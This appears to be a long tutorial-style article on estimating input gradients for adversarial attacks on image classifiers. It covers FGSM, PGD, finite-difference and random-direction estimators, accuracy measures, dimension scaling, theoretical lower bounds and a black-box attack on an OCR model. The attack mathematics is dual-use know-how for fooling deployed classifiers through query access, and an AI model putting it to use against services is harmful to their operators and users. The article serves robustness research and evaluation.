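# Estimating input gradients in high-dimensional spaces for attacks and defences on neural networks

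## What an input gradient is and how its accuracy is measured

An input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a model's loss with respect to each of its input values. Attackers use it to find small changes to an input that cause an error, and defenders use it to produce such changes during training and testing. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes the colour values of an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The number of input values, called the input dimension $d$, is large. A photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. A photograph from the ImageNet dataset commonly enters the network as 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values.

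The loss $L(x, y)$ is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ of an image $x$ a low probability. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability: about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The input gradient $g$ collects the $d$ slopes $\partial L/\partial x_i$. As Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, it amounts to a linear approximation of the model near $x$. If $\delta$ is a small change to the image,

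$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + g\cdot\delta .$$

Anyone with the network's weights can compute $g$ by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. This takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, however large $d$ is.

### Attacks and training that follow the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it lies within a perturbation limit $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified one. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, no single input value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\epsilon$. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis with a testing tool, gives 8/255 as the standard $\ell_\infty$ limit on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned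 categorization* (2026) come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks them at 4/255. An $\epsilon$ means little without its norm, because changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 6.1.

The simplest attack comes straight from the linear approximation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, asked which $\delta$ makes $g\cdot\delta$ largest when no coordinate may exceed $\epsilon$. Each coordinate contributes $g_i\delta_i$ independently of the others, so the best choice is to move every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own slope:

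$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The predicted rise in loss is $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. If the slopes have average size $m$ across $d$ pixels, this equals $\epsilon m d$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and his co-authors considered this the main reason adversarial examples exist. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples they made with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

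A real loss bends, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\eta$, recomputes the gradient after each and brings the result back inside the limit:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\,(x_t + \eta\, s_t).$$

Here $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point in it, and $s_t$ is $g/\|g\|_2$ for an $\ell_2$ limit or $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker increases the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that such searches might miss isolated points with much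 higher loss.

Neither form of $s_t$ depends on the length of $g$. The $\ell_2$ step keeps only the direction of $g$, and the $\ell_\infty$ step keeps only the sign of each coordinate. An attacker therefore needs to estimate only the direction or the signs, and the estimate can be badly scaled. If $g$ is exactly zero, there is no step.

Defenders need gradients because the best-established defence consists of running the attack during training. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on an equal mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a general objective,

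$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ ranges over the allowed perturbations. In practice PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training image, and the weights then take an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. Every PGD step costs an input gradient. Several of the ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* went through 300 passes over the training set with three PGD steps each, which for 1.28 million images comes to more than a billion input gradients. Nobody would estimate that many from outputs if backpropagation were available. The defence also has a price in ordinary accuracy: *VanillaBench* (2026) puts the ten most robust models in each of its tracks 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below the median standard model on clean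 images.

Testing a defence also requires gradients. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. A poor gradient weakens the attack, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high.

### What an attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows and what the model returns. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights, and so can compute $g$. NIST studies this case mainly because it tests a system against a worst-case adversary. With score-based access, the attacker sends an input and receives the model's confidence scores, which are either probabilities or the raw numbers (logits) from which the network calculates them. With label-only access, which NIST calls decision-based, the attacker receives only the predicted label.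 Each input sent to the model is one query.

An attacker who sees the model's scores can use them to calculate a loss, and can choose which loss to use. Cross-entropy requires only the probability of the correct label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the largest and second-largest probabilities, which the attacker tries to shrink. These losses have different gradients, so the accuracy of an estimate always refers to a particular loss. Such losses can't be calculated from the label alone, which is constant almost everywhere and changes only at the boundary between classes. Label-only attacks therefore have to get their directions from that boundary.

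### Finite differences

An attacker with scores can measure a slope in the way a surveyor would, by comparing the height at two nearby points. Take a probe direction $u$ and a small probe size $h$. The one-sided finite difference is

$$\frac{L(x+hu,y)-L(x,y)}{h}\approx g\cdot u .$$

Probing each input coordinate in turn recovers the whole gradient in $d+1$ queries, because every difference can use the same $L(x,y)$. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, calculated that one gradient takes 268,204 queries for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values. PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

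The cheaper course is to probe $q$ random directions, with $q$ far below $d$, and to average them, each weighted by the slope found along it:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+hu_i,y)-L(x,y)}{h}\,u_i .$$

This random-direction estimator takes $q+1$ queries. An attacker can run PGD with $\hat g$ in place of $g$, as in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018).

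The two-sided version steps both ways along each direction and uses

$$\frac{L(x+hu,y)-L(x-hu,y)}{2h},$$

for $2q$ queries in all. The second query pays for the removal of an error due to curvature. Suppose that along some direction the loss changes by $0.5h + 2h^2$, so that the true slope at $x$ is 0.5. With $h = 0.1$ the one-sided difference gives $0.07/0.1 = 0.7$. The two-sided difference gives $(0.07-(-0.03))/0.2 = 0.5$, because the squared term is the same on both sides and cancels. Against that, a budget of 100 queries buys 99 one-sided directions or 50 two-sided ones. Both versions remain in use: among the attacks in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), natural evolution strategies (NES) probes pairs of opposite directions and ZO-signSGD takes one-sided differences.

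Shrinking $h$ also reduces the curvature error, but numerical precision and noise limit how small $h$ can usefully be, so Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. For example, if a service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, a shift of 0.0004 appears as either no change or a change of 0.001, and dividing by a tiny $h$ magnifies that error.

### Three measures of accuracy

The most direct way to compare $\hat g$ with $g$ is the relative squared error, $\|\hat g-g\|_2^2/\|g\|_2^2$. It is 0 when the estimate is exact and 1 when every entry of $\hat g$ is zero. Theoretical work tends to use this quantity. For example, Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, express the expected squared error of an estimator as a multiple of $\|g\|_2^2$.

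This error changes with the length of the estimate, as *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) points out. That is awkward for attacks, which usually normalise length away. The length of $\hat g$ can depend purely on convention. The estimator averages to $g$ if the random directions have length $\sqrt d$, but to $g/d$ if they have length 1. For an ImageNet photograph, $g/d$ points the same way as $g$ but is 150,528 times shorter. Cheng and colleagues therefore score the estimate after multiplying it by the non-negative constant that minimises the expected error.

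Cosine similarity avoids the problem from the start:

$$\cos(\hat g, g)=\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The cosine between $\hat g$ and $g$ is 1 for perfect alignment, 0 for none, and negative when a small step along $\hat g$ would lower the loss. For a single estimate with positive cosine, the relative squared error after the best rescaling is exactly $1-\cos^2$, so either quantity can be computed from the other. In an $\ell_2$ attack, a step of length $\epsilon$ along $\hat g$ raises the linearised loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2\cos(\hat g, g)$, so a cosine of 0.3 gives 30% of the rise that the true gradient would have given. Ilyas and colleagues define the attacker's task similarly, as finding the unit vector with the largest expected inner product with $g$.

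For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the natural measure of accuracy is the share of coordinates whose sign is correct, which is one half on average for random guessing. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, built an attack on this idea and treat minimising the number of wrong signs as equivalent to maximising the slope of the loss along the sign vector. The true sign vector is the best answer to both, but the two goals can rank imperfect answers differently, because a wrong sign on a steep coordinate reduces the slope more than one on a shallow coordinate.

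A gradient with four coordinates shows how far the measures can diverge. Let $g = (9, 3, 3, 1)$, which has length 10, and consider three estimates:

- A = (9, 3, −1, −1)
- B = (27, 9, 9, −3)
- C = (1, 1, 1, 1)

| | Relative squared error | Cosine similarity | Correct signs | Predicted loss rise, $\ell_2$ step | Predicted loss rise, $\ell_\infty$ step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.20** | 0.90 | 50% | 9.0 $\epsilon$ | 8 $\epsilon$ |
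| B | 4.12 | **0.98** | 75% | **9.8 $\epsilon$** | 14 $\epsilon$ |
| C | 0.72 | 0.80 | **100%** | 8.0 $\epsilon$ | **16 $\epsilon$** |

A has the smallest squared error but is not the best choice for either attack. B has a large squared error only because it is three times too long, and dividing it by three reduces the error to 0.04. C contains no information about which coordinates matter, but an $\ell_\infty$ attacker could not do better with the true gradient.

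The sign count can also mislead, because it ignores the size of the slopes. If B had the wrong sign on the first coordinate instead of the last, three signs in four would still be correct, but the $\ell_\infty$ step would change the linearised loss by $-9+3+3+1=-2$ times $\epsilon$, so the attack would slightly lower the loss it is meant to raise. When a paper reports the share of correct signs, it is worth checking whether that share weights each coordinate by the size of its slope.

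All of these measures require the true gradient, so an attacker who has only scores cannot calculate them exactly. An evaluator who has the network's weights can run the estimator on the network's outputs alone, then compare its estimate with the gradient from backpropagation.

### Noisy gradients and misleading ones

That comparison assumes that the gradient from backpropagation, $g$, is worth matching. For an undefended classifier it generally is, and the attacker's difficulty is that a limited number of queries gives only a noisy estimate of it. For a fixed number of queries, the noise grows with $d$. More queries, better probe directions or prior knowledge of the gradient can reduce the noise.

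Even with full access to the model, an evaluator can compute a gradient that has no sampling noise but is still useless. Sometimes the defence includes an operation without a usable derivative, so backpropagation returns something other than the slope of the defended model. In other cases, known as gradient masking, the derivative is correct but uninformative, even though adversarial examples lie nearby. An estimate with a cosine similarity of 1 to such a gradient is equally useless. Estimating the gradient from queries does not necessarily help, because finite differences are also zero where the loss is flat, unless $h$ is large enough to reach beyond the flat region.

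Ross and Doshi-Velez found masking when they tested defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one. On MNIST, the distilled network's loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM left most images unchanged and accuracy under attack looked excellent. However, perturbations made on a different network fooled the distilled one. When the researchers changed the loss to aim the attack at a chosen wrong label, the gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled network was about as vulnerable as the others.

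## Why estimates get noisier as the input dimension grows

Even when a classifier has an informative gradient and the attacker sees its scores, the random-direction estimator has to recover $d$ unknown slopes from $q$ measurements, and $q$ is usually a small fraction of $d$. A short calculation gives the expected size of the resulting error.

### The error from a single direction

Take a probe direction $u$ of length $\sqrt d$. A simple way to make one is to toss a coin for each coordinate and set it to +1 or −1. If $h$ is tiny, the finite difference along $u$ equals the slope $g\cdot u$, and the estimate from this one direction is $\hat g = (g\cdot u)\,u$. Because $u_i^2 = 1$, its $i$-th coordinate is

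$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j\neq i} g_j\,u_i u_j .$$

The first term is the slope that the attacker wants. The sum contains every other slope in the image, each with a random sign. It averages to zero over many tosses, so the estimator is right on average. For any one direction, though, the sum has an expected square of $\|g\|_2^2 - g_i^2$. Adding this up over all $d$ coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|_2^2 = d\,\|g\|_2^2-\|g\|_2^2=(d-1)\,\|g\|_2^2 .$$

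The measured difference is a single number that mixes all $d$ slopes, and the estimator copies that mixture into every coordinate.

For example, suppose the gradient is $g=(9,3,3,1)$. Probing along $u=(1,-1,1,1)$ gives a slope of $9-3+3+1=10$, so the estimate is $(10,-10,10,10)$. The error is $(1,-13,7,9)$, which has squared length 300. This is three times $\|g\|_2^2$, exactly the average for $d=4$. The squared error depends on the direction drawn, and would have been 132 for $(1,-1,-1,1)$ and 612 for $(1,1,1,1)$.

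The result holds for coin tosses and for any other random directions of length $\sqrt d$ whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, because then $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|_2^2=\mathbb{E}[(g\cdot u)^2\,\|u\|_2^2]=d\,\|g\|_2^2$. Ma and Huang prove that no distribution with uncorrelated coordinates of this size has a smaller expected squared error, although some directions of varying length also reach this minimum of $(d-1)\|g\|_2^2$. Gaussian directions, whose length varies slightly from draw to draw, have an expected squared error of $(d+1)\|g\|_2^2$. For an ImageNet photograph, the two factors are 150,527 and 150,529, so the difference has no practical effect. The step $h$ must also be smaller in higher dimensions, because a probe moves the image by a distance of $h\sqrt d$.

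### Averaging many directions

The errors of independent directions partly cancel. Averaging $q$ of them divides the expected squared error by $q$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|_2^2=\frac{d-1}{q}\,\|g\|_2^2 .$$

For an ImageNet photograph and 100 directions, the relative squared error is about 1,505, compared with 1 for an estimate of all zeros.

The cosine similarity gives a less absurd picture. On average $\hat g\cdot g$ equals $\|g\|_2^2$, and the squared length of $\hat g$ averages $\|g\|_2^2\,(1+(d-1)/q)$. Putting these averages into the formula for the cosine gives

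$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d-1}} .$$

This is an approximation because the cosine of an average case is not quite the average cosine. With 100 directions, individual estimates typically deviate from it by about 7%. Cheng and colleagues prove a theorem that leads to the same expression without approximation. For uniformly random directions, the expected relative squared error after the best rescaling is exactly $1-q/(q+d-1)$.

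The table applies these formulas to four common input sizes. The three middle columns assume 100 directions. The share of correct signs also assumes that all slopes have the same size; if they differ, the estimated sign is correct more often for steeper coordinates.

| Input | $d$ | Relative squared error | Cosine similarity | Correct signs | Directions needed for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
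| MNIST digit | 784 | 7.8 | 0.34 | 64% | 261 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 31 | 0.18 | 57% | 1,024 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1,505 | 0.026 | 51.0% | 50,176 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 268,203 | 2,682 | 0.019 | 50.8% | 89,401 |

The last column comes from solving the cosine formula for $q$. A cosine of $c$ takes

$$q=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}\,(d-1)$$

directions, which for $c=0.5$ is a third of $d-1$. While $q$ is far below $d$, the cosine grows with the square root of $q$, so an attacker who wants to double it has to pay for four times as many directions.

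The relative squared error is 1,505 even though the cosine is positive, because the estimate is about 39 times as long as $g$. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), a score-based attack on image classifiers, shortens the estimate. It probes along directions of length 1 and multiplies the result by a factor $b$, where $b=d$ would make the estimate correct on average. The paper's upper bound on the error is smallest when $b$ is close to $q$, provided that $q$ is far below $d$, so the attack uses $b=q$. The exact calculation gives a best value of $dq/(q+d-1)$, which is also close to $q$ under that condition. For 100 directions on an ImageNet photograph, setting $b=q$ reduces the relative squared error from 1,505 to 0.9993, while the cosine stays at 0.026.

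The same effect explains Ma and Huang's remark that smaller perturbations consistently give more accurate estimates. If the probes have squared length $\delta d$, the estimate from a single probe has an expected relative squared error of $\delta^2 d-2\delta+1$, which is $d-1$ at $\delta=1$ and just under 1 at $\delta=1/d$. Smaller probes help an optimiser whose step length depends on the length of the estimate, because it no longer takes very large steps in poor directions. PGD doesn't benefit, because it normalises the estimate first.

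### Almost every direction is perpendicular to the gradient

Estimates get noisier because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the gradient $g$. The squares of a random unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. If the first axis points along $g$, the first coordinate is the cosine of the angle between the random vector and $g$, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt d$. In a plane this is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, while for an ImageNet photograph it is 0.0026, an angle of 89.85 degrees.

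A probe therefore moves the image almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient $g$. It still helps because the estimator uses the sign of the measured slope. It adds a positive multiple of $u$ if the loss rises along $u$ and of $-u$ if the loss falls, so each contribution has a small positive component along $g$. Over $q$ directions, the total of these components grows in proportion to $q$, while the total of the perpendicular parts grows only in proportion to $\sqrt q$ because they point in unrelated directions.

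With one direction, the sideways part is typically about $\sqrt{d-1}$ times as long as the uphill part. With $q$ directions, the ratio falls to about $\sqrt{(d-1)/q}$, which is still 39 to 1 for 100 directions on an ImageNet photograph. Weighting and averaging the directions still improves the estimate. Its cosine with the true gradient is 0.026, compared with about 0.007 if the attacker kept only the steepest of the 100 directions.

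### How close the estimator comes to the best possible

It is natural to suspect that a cleverer calculation could extract more from the same measurements. Ilyas and colleagues examined this by treating gradient estimation as a linear regression. They write the $q$ probe directions, scaled to a length of about 1, as the rows of a matrix $A$. The measured slopes then form a vector $y=Ag$, which is a system of $q$ equations in $d$ unknowns. When $q$ is smaller than $d$, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements, and the least-squares method selects the shortest of them:

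$$\hat g_{\mathrm{LS}}=A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}y .$$

The random-direction estimator is proportional to $A^{\top}y$. Apart from its length, it differs from $A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}y$ only by the factor $(AA^{\top})^{-1}$. The entries of $AA^{\top}$ are the inner products of the probe directions. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the others are close to 0 because random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. The factor therefore changes the estimate very little as long as $q$ is far below $d$.

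$\hat g_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is the projection of $g$ onto the subspace that the probes span. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, show that this projection is the best estimate the measurements allow, judged by its squared cosine with $g$. This is because the measurements determine only the part of $g$ inside the subspace, so adding a component from outside it is as likely to move the estimate away from $g$ as towards it.

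Cheng and colleagues also calculate that the expected squared cosine is $q/d$ for $q$ mutually perpendicular random directions, compared with $q/(q+d-1)$ for independent ones. With 100 directions, the corresponding cosines are 0.36 and 0.34 for an MNIST digit. For an ImageNet photograph, the two cosines agree to three decimal places.

The two methods give noticeably different results only when $q$ becomes comparable with $d$, because independent directions increasingly overlap with earlier ones. With $q=d$, perpendicular directions recover the gradient completely, while the average over independent ones has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the gradient. Reaching 0.9 on an ImageNet photograph takes about 122,000 perpendicular directions or 642,000 independent ones. An attacker who can measure that many directions would do better to probe each coordinate once.

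This comparison supports the equivalence more convincingly than the original proof does. The theorem of Ilyas and colleagues limits how far $\hat g_{\mathrm{LS}}\cdot g$ can exceed $A^{\top}y\cdot g$. With probability at least $1-p$, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{(q/d)\log^3(q/p)}\,\|g\|_2^2$, which vanishes as $d$ grows. They describe the bound as non-vacuous, but their figure for 300,000 input values and 100 queries, $\tfrac54\|g\|_2^2$, is larger than the gap can ever be, because the first inner product never exceeds $\|g\|_2^2$ and the second is never negative. For 10 queries they obtain $\tfrac12\|g\|_2^2$, while the inner products are typically about $0.00003\,\|g\|_2^2$.

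### What the optimality result assumes

The claim that the standard estimator is optimal combines this equivalence with two results about least squares, each with its own conditions. The first applies when there are as many probes as input values. If the directions are fixed and known, and each measured slope has independent Gaussian noise of the same size, then least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. The proof uses the inverse of $A^{\top}A$, which does not exist when $q<d$, so it does not cover an attacker with 100 probes. For that case, Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Ron Meir that the shortest solution has the smallest variance among estimators that reproduce the measurements exactly.

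Both results treat finite differences as linear measurements of $g$, so $h$ has to be small enough for curvature not to matter. Neither covers an attacker who chooses each direction after seeing the previous answers. For a noise-free, exactly linear loss, a symmetry argument covers this case. Suppose that $g$ is equally likely to point in any direction. After a few probes the attacker knows the part of $g$ inside the probed subspace, but the remainder is still equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to that subspace. Each new probe perpendicular to the earlier ones therefore captures on average $1/d$ of $\|g\|_2^2$, and no other choice does better. So no strategy with $q+1$ queries can achieve an average cosine above $\sqrt{q/d}$. For an ImageNet photograph and $q=100$ this bound is 0.026, which the standard estimator matches to three decimals.

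The assumption that matters most in practice is that the attacker knows nothing about $g$ in advance. If most of the gradient were concentrated in a few coordinates, for example, compressive sensing could recover it from far fewer measurements than least squares needs. Ilyas and colleagues looked for such sparsity in the gradients of Inception v3 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They examined the pixel values, a wavelet representation that separates coarse from fine detail, and axes fitted to the data by principal component analysis. None of the three made the gradients noticeably sparse, though they acknowledge that some other representation might. Image gradients do have other regularities, and an attacker who uses them as a prior can exceed $\sqrt{q/d}$.

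### Lower bounds for a whole optimisation

The limits so far concern one gradient at one point. An attacker cares about the whole sequence of steps, and many inaccurate steps might conceivably add up to good progress. Cheng and colleagues show how accuracy affects each step when an algorithm minimises a smooth function. Let $M$ be an upper limit on the curvature. If the slope along a unit direction $v$ is $s=g\cdot v$, a step of length $\eta$ down that slope reduces the function by at least $\eta s-\tfrac12M\eta^2$. The best choice is $\eta=s/M$, which guarantees a reduction of

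$$\frac{s^2}{2M}=\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2M}\cos^2(v,g).$$

When the expected squared cosine is $q/d$, a step has $q/d$ of the guaranteed progress of a true gradient step. For 100 directions on an ImageNet photograph, that fraction is 1/1,505. For convex functions, where an algorithm can't get stuck in a separate local minimum, Cheng and colleagues derive a guarantee with a number of steps proportional to $d/q$. Each step uses about $q$ queries, so the total number of queries depends on $d$ but not on $q$, and the guarantee is the same whether an attacker takes a few accurate steps or many inaccurate ones.

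That result covers one family of algorithms, and Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) asked in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* whether any algorithm could do better. They consider convex problems where the loss is an average over random data. At each iteration, the algorithm receives the loss on one random data item at two points of its choice. The solution must lie in a ball of radius $R$, and $G$ bounds the typical length of the gradient. After $k$ iterations, an algorithm with access to gradients gets within about $GR/\sqrt k$ of the lowest loss, while a random-direction method using pairs of loss values gets within about $GR\sqrt{d/k}$.

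Their lower bound has the same form. For every algorithm there is a problem, with nothing more complicated than linear losses, on which the expected gap after $k\ge d$ iterations is at least

$$\frac{GR}{24}\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

The bound stays at $GR/24$ while the number of iterations $k$ is below $d$. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss thus takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ iterations with pairs of values, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ with gradients. If the algorithm receives $m$ values per iteration instead of two, the rate becomes $GR\sqrt{d/(mk)}$. This depends on $m$ and $k$ only through the total number of values $mk$, so a few accurate steps give the same rate as many less accurate ones that use the same total.

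Getting two loss values for the same data item helps considerably, because the item's particular effect on the loss largely cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. Duchi and colleagues show that with only one value per item, the number of evaluations needed for general convex losses rises to at least the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

Alabdulkareem and Honorio (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, bound the error of the gradient estimate itself, without assuming convexity. In their setting, every returned value contains fresh random noise. They measure the error as the sum of the absolute errors in all coordinates, and find that with $T$ queries no estimator can guarantee an error below a constant times $\sqrt{d/T}$. Probing each coordinate in turn leaves only $T/d$ queries for each of the $d$ slopes, so even for a function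 whose third and higher derivatives are zero, the total error is of order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt T$. This is $d$ times the lower bound, so they conclude that better estimators may exist.

Neither lower bound applies directly to an attack on an ordinary classifier, because its loss is not convex and its scores contain no random noise. Without noise, $d+1$ queries would recover the whole gradient if the loss were linear. The bounds do show that the dependence on $d$ is not peculiar to the random-direction estimator, and they are more relevant to attacks on a service that deliberately randomises its scores.

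### Cost per step and accuracy per step

The random-direction estimator uses $q+1$ or $2q$ queries. Neither count contains $d$, which has led to the impression that the method avoids the problem of dimension altogether.

For example, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attack DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of documents. The attacker sees only the transcribed text, so the loss has to come from the similarity between two transcriptions. They use $q = 4$ two-sided Gaussian directions per step and correctly say that the number of queries this takes, $2q$, does not depend on the image dimension. They then say the same of the whole attack. With one further query per step to check progress, $T$ steps take about $(2q+1)T$ queries, which they say does not grow with the image's resolution and makes the attack practical on a tight query budget.

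That holds only if $q$ and $T$ stay fixed, in which case the accuracy falls as $d$ grows. With four directions, the cosine is about 0.07 for an MNIST digit, 0.005 for an ImageNet photograph and 0.001 for a colour page of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which has 3.1 million input values. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples $d$, which halves the cosine. To keep the accuracy constant, $q$ has to grow in proportion to $d$. If $q$ stays fixed instead, the guarantees for smooth convex functions require the number of steps to grow in proportion to $d$.

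Even these cosines are too high for a transcription model. They assume a smooth loss, but transcribed text changes in jumps. The pipeline also rounds each image to 8-bit values and compresses it as a JPEG, which can erase the effect of a small probe. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with at most 181 queries per page, and none of the nine completed pages met their success criterion of 0.05 or less similarity to the original transcription. We can't separate the effect of dimension in this pilot from the effects of compression and the text-based loss. Sun and colleagues do list being query-intensive as a limitation of the method, even though it uses a fixed number of queries per step.

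The same mistake can distort a robustness test. An evaluator who moves a score-based attack from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet and leaves $q$ at 100 reduces the cosine from 0.18 to 0.026. If the measured robust accuracy then rises, the weaker estimate may be the cause, which the evaluator can check directly by rerunning the attack with a larger $q$.

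## How accurate a gradient an attack needs

An attack can succeed with very inaccurate gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues ran the NES attack on Inception v3 with 100 queries per step and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. If those queries form 50 opposite pairs, as is usual for NES, each estimate has a cosine of about 0.014 with the true gradient, an angle of 89.2 degrees. The attack still succeeded on 77.8% of the images within 10,000 queries. Successful attacks took 1,735 queries on average, less than 1% of the 268,204 needed for a single complete gradient.

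### The gain from one step

For an $\ell_2$ step, a cosine of 0.014 gives 1.4% of the first-order rise in loss that the true gradient would give. Sign steps follow a similar rule. Let $p$ be the share of coordinates whose estimated sign is correct. A correct sign adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. If errors are equally likely on steep and shallow coordinates, the expected rise is

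$$p\,\epsilon\|g\|_1-(1-p)\,\epsilon\|g\|_1=(2p-1)\,\epsilon\|g\|_1 ,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Guessing every sign gives no expected rise, and getting 60% right gives a fifth of the rise from a perfect FGSM step.

The random-direction estimator does better than this formula suggests because it makes fewer errors on steep coordinates. For example, if the slopes of an ImageNet photograph follow a normal distribution, the estimator gets about 50.8% of the signs right with 100 directions. The formula then gives 1.6% of the maximum rise, but the actual figure is 2.6%.

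Whether such a small rise is enough depends on how close the image already is to a wrong label. Suppose that the loss is the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that the prediction changes when the loss passes zero. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the length of the shortest step along the true gradient that changes the prediction. If the loss is linear, a step along an estimate with cosine $c$ has to be $1/c$ times as long, so it succeeds within the limit $\epsilon$ if

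$$c\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon^*}{\epsilon}.$$

For sign steps, $2p-1$ replaces $c$. If the true gradient can push an ImageNet photograph over the boundary with a fiftieth of the limit, the attacker needs a cosine of only 0.02, or about 60 random directions. If the true gradient needs half of the limit, the attacker needs a cosine of 0.5, or about 50,000 directions. The required accuracy therefore depends mostly on the classifier and the limit, and rough gradient estimates can be enough to attack undefended classifiers.

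### The sign-accuracy experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient an attack needs. They computed the true gradient for each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign on a chosen percentage of the coordinates, and set the others to +1 or −1 at random. Then they took one FGSM step of size 0.05. When they kept the correct signs on a random 20% of the coordinates, the classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong.

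The 20% figure understates the estimate's accuracy, because half of the randomly set signs are also correct by chance. The share of correct signs is therefore $p=0.2+0.8/2=0.6$. The expected first-order rise is a fifth of the maximum, the same as a perfect FGSM step of size 0.01 would give.

The gradient may also not account for all of the errors. The rate is a share of random images, and the classifier may have got some of them wrong before the attack. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on Inception v3, the classifier got 208 of their 1,000 ImageNet images wrong before the attack. If the original rate includes a similar proportion of such images, the step fooled about half of the images that the classifier had got right.

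A change of 0.05 to every pixel value can mislead a classifier even if the change contains no information about the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, in random colours. On VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the median successful attack took one query, so the stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successful attacks. The limit of 0.05 is more than three times the 4/255 now usual for robust ImageNet models.

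Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly extended the experiment to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and counted only images that the classifier originally got right. With correct signs on the steepest 30% of coordinates, one step fooled about 70% of the images on all three datasets. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, these coordinates account for 58% of $\|g\|_1$, so the step achieves 58% of the maximum rise, compared with 30% for a random 30% of coordinates.

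### How small gains add up

The NES estimates are far less accurate than the spoiled gradients in that experiment, but the attack takes many steps. Each step of length $\eta$ moves the image by $c\eta$ along the gradient and almost $\eta$ sideways. As with averaged probe directions, the total movement along the gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while the sideways movement grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the cosine between the whole perturbation and the gradient is about $c\sqrt T$.

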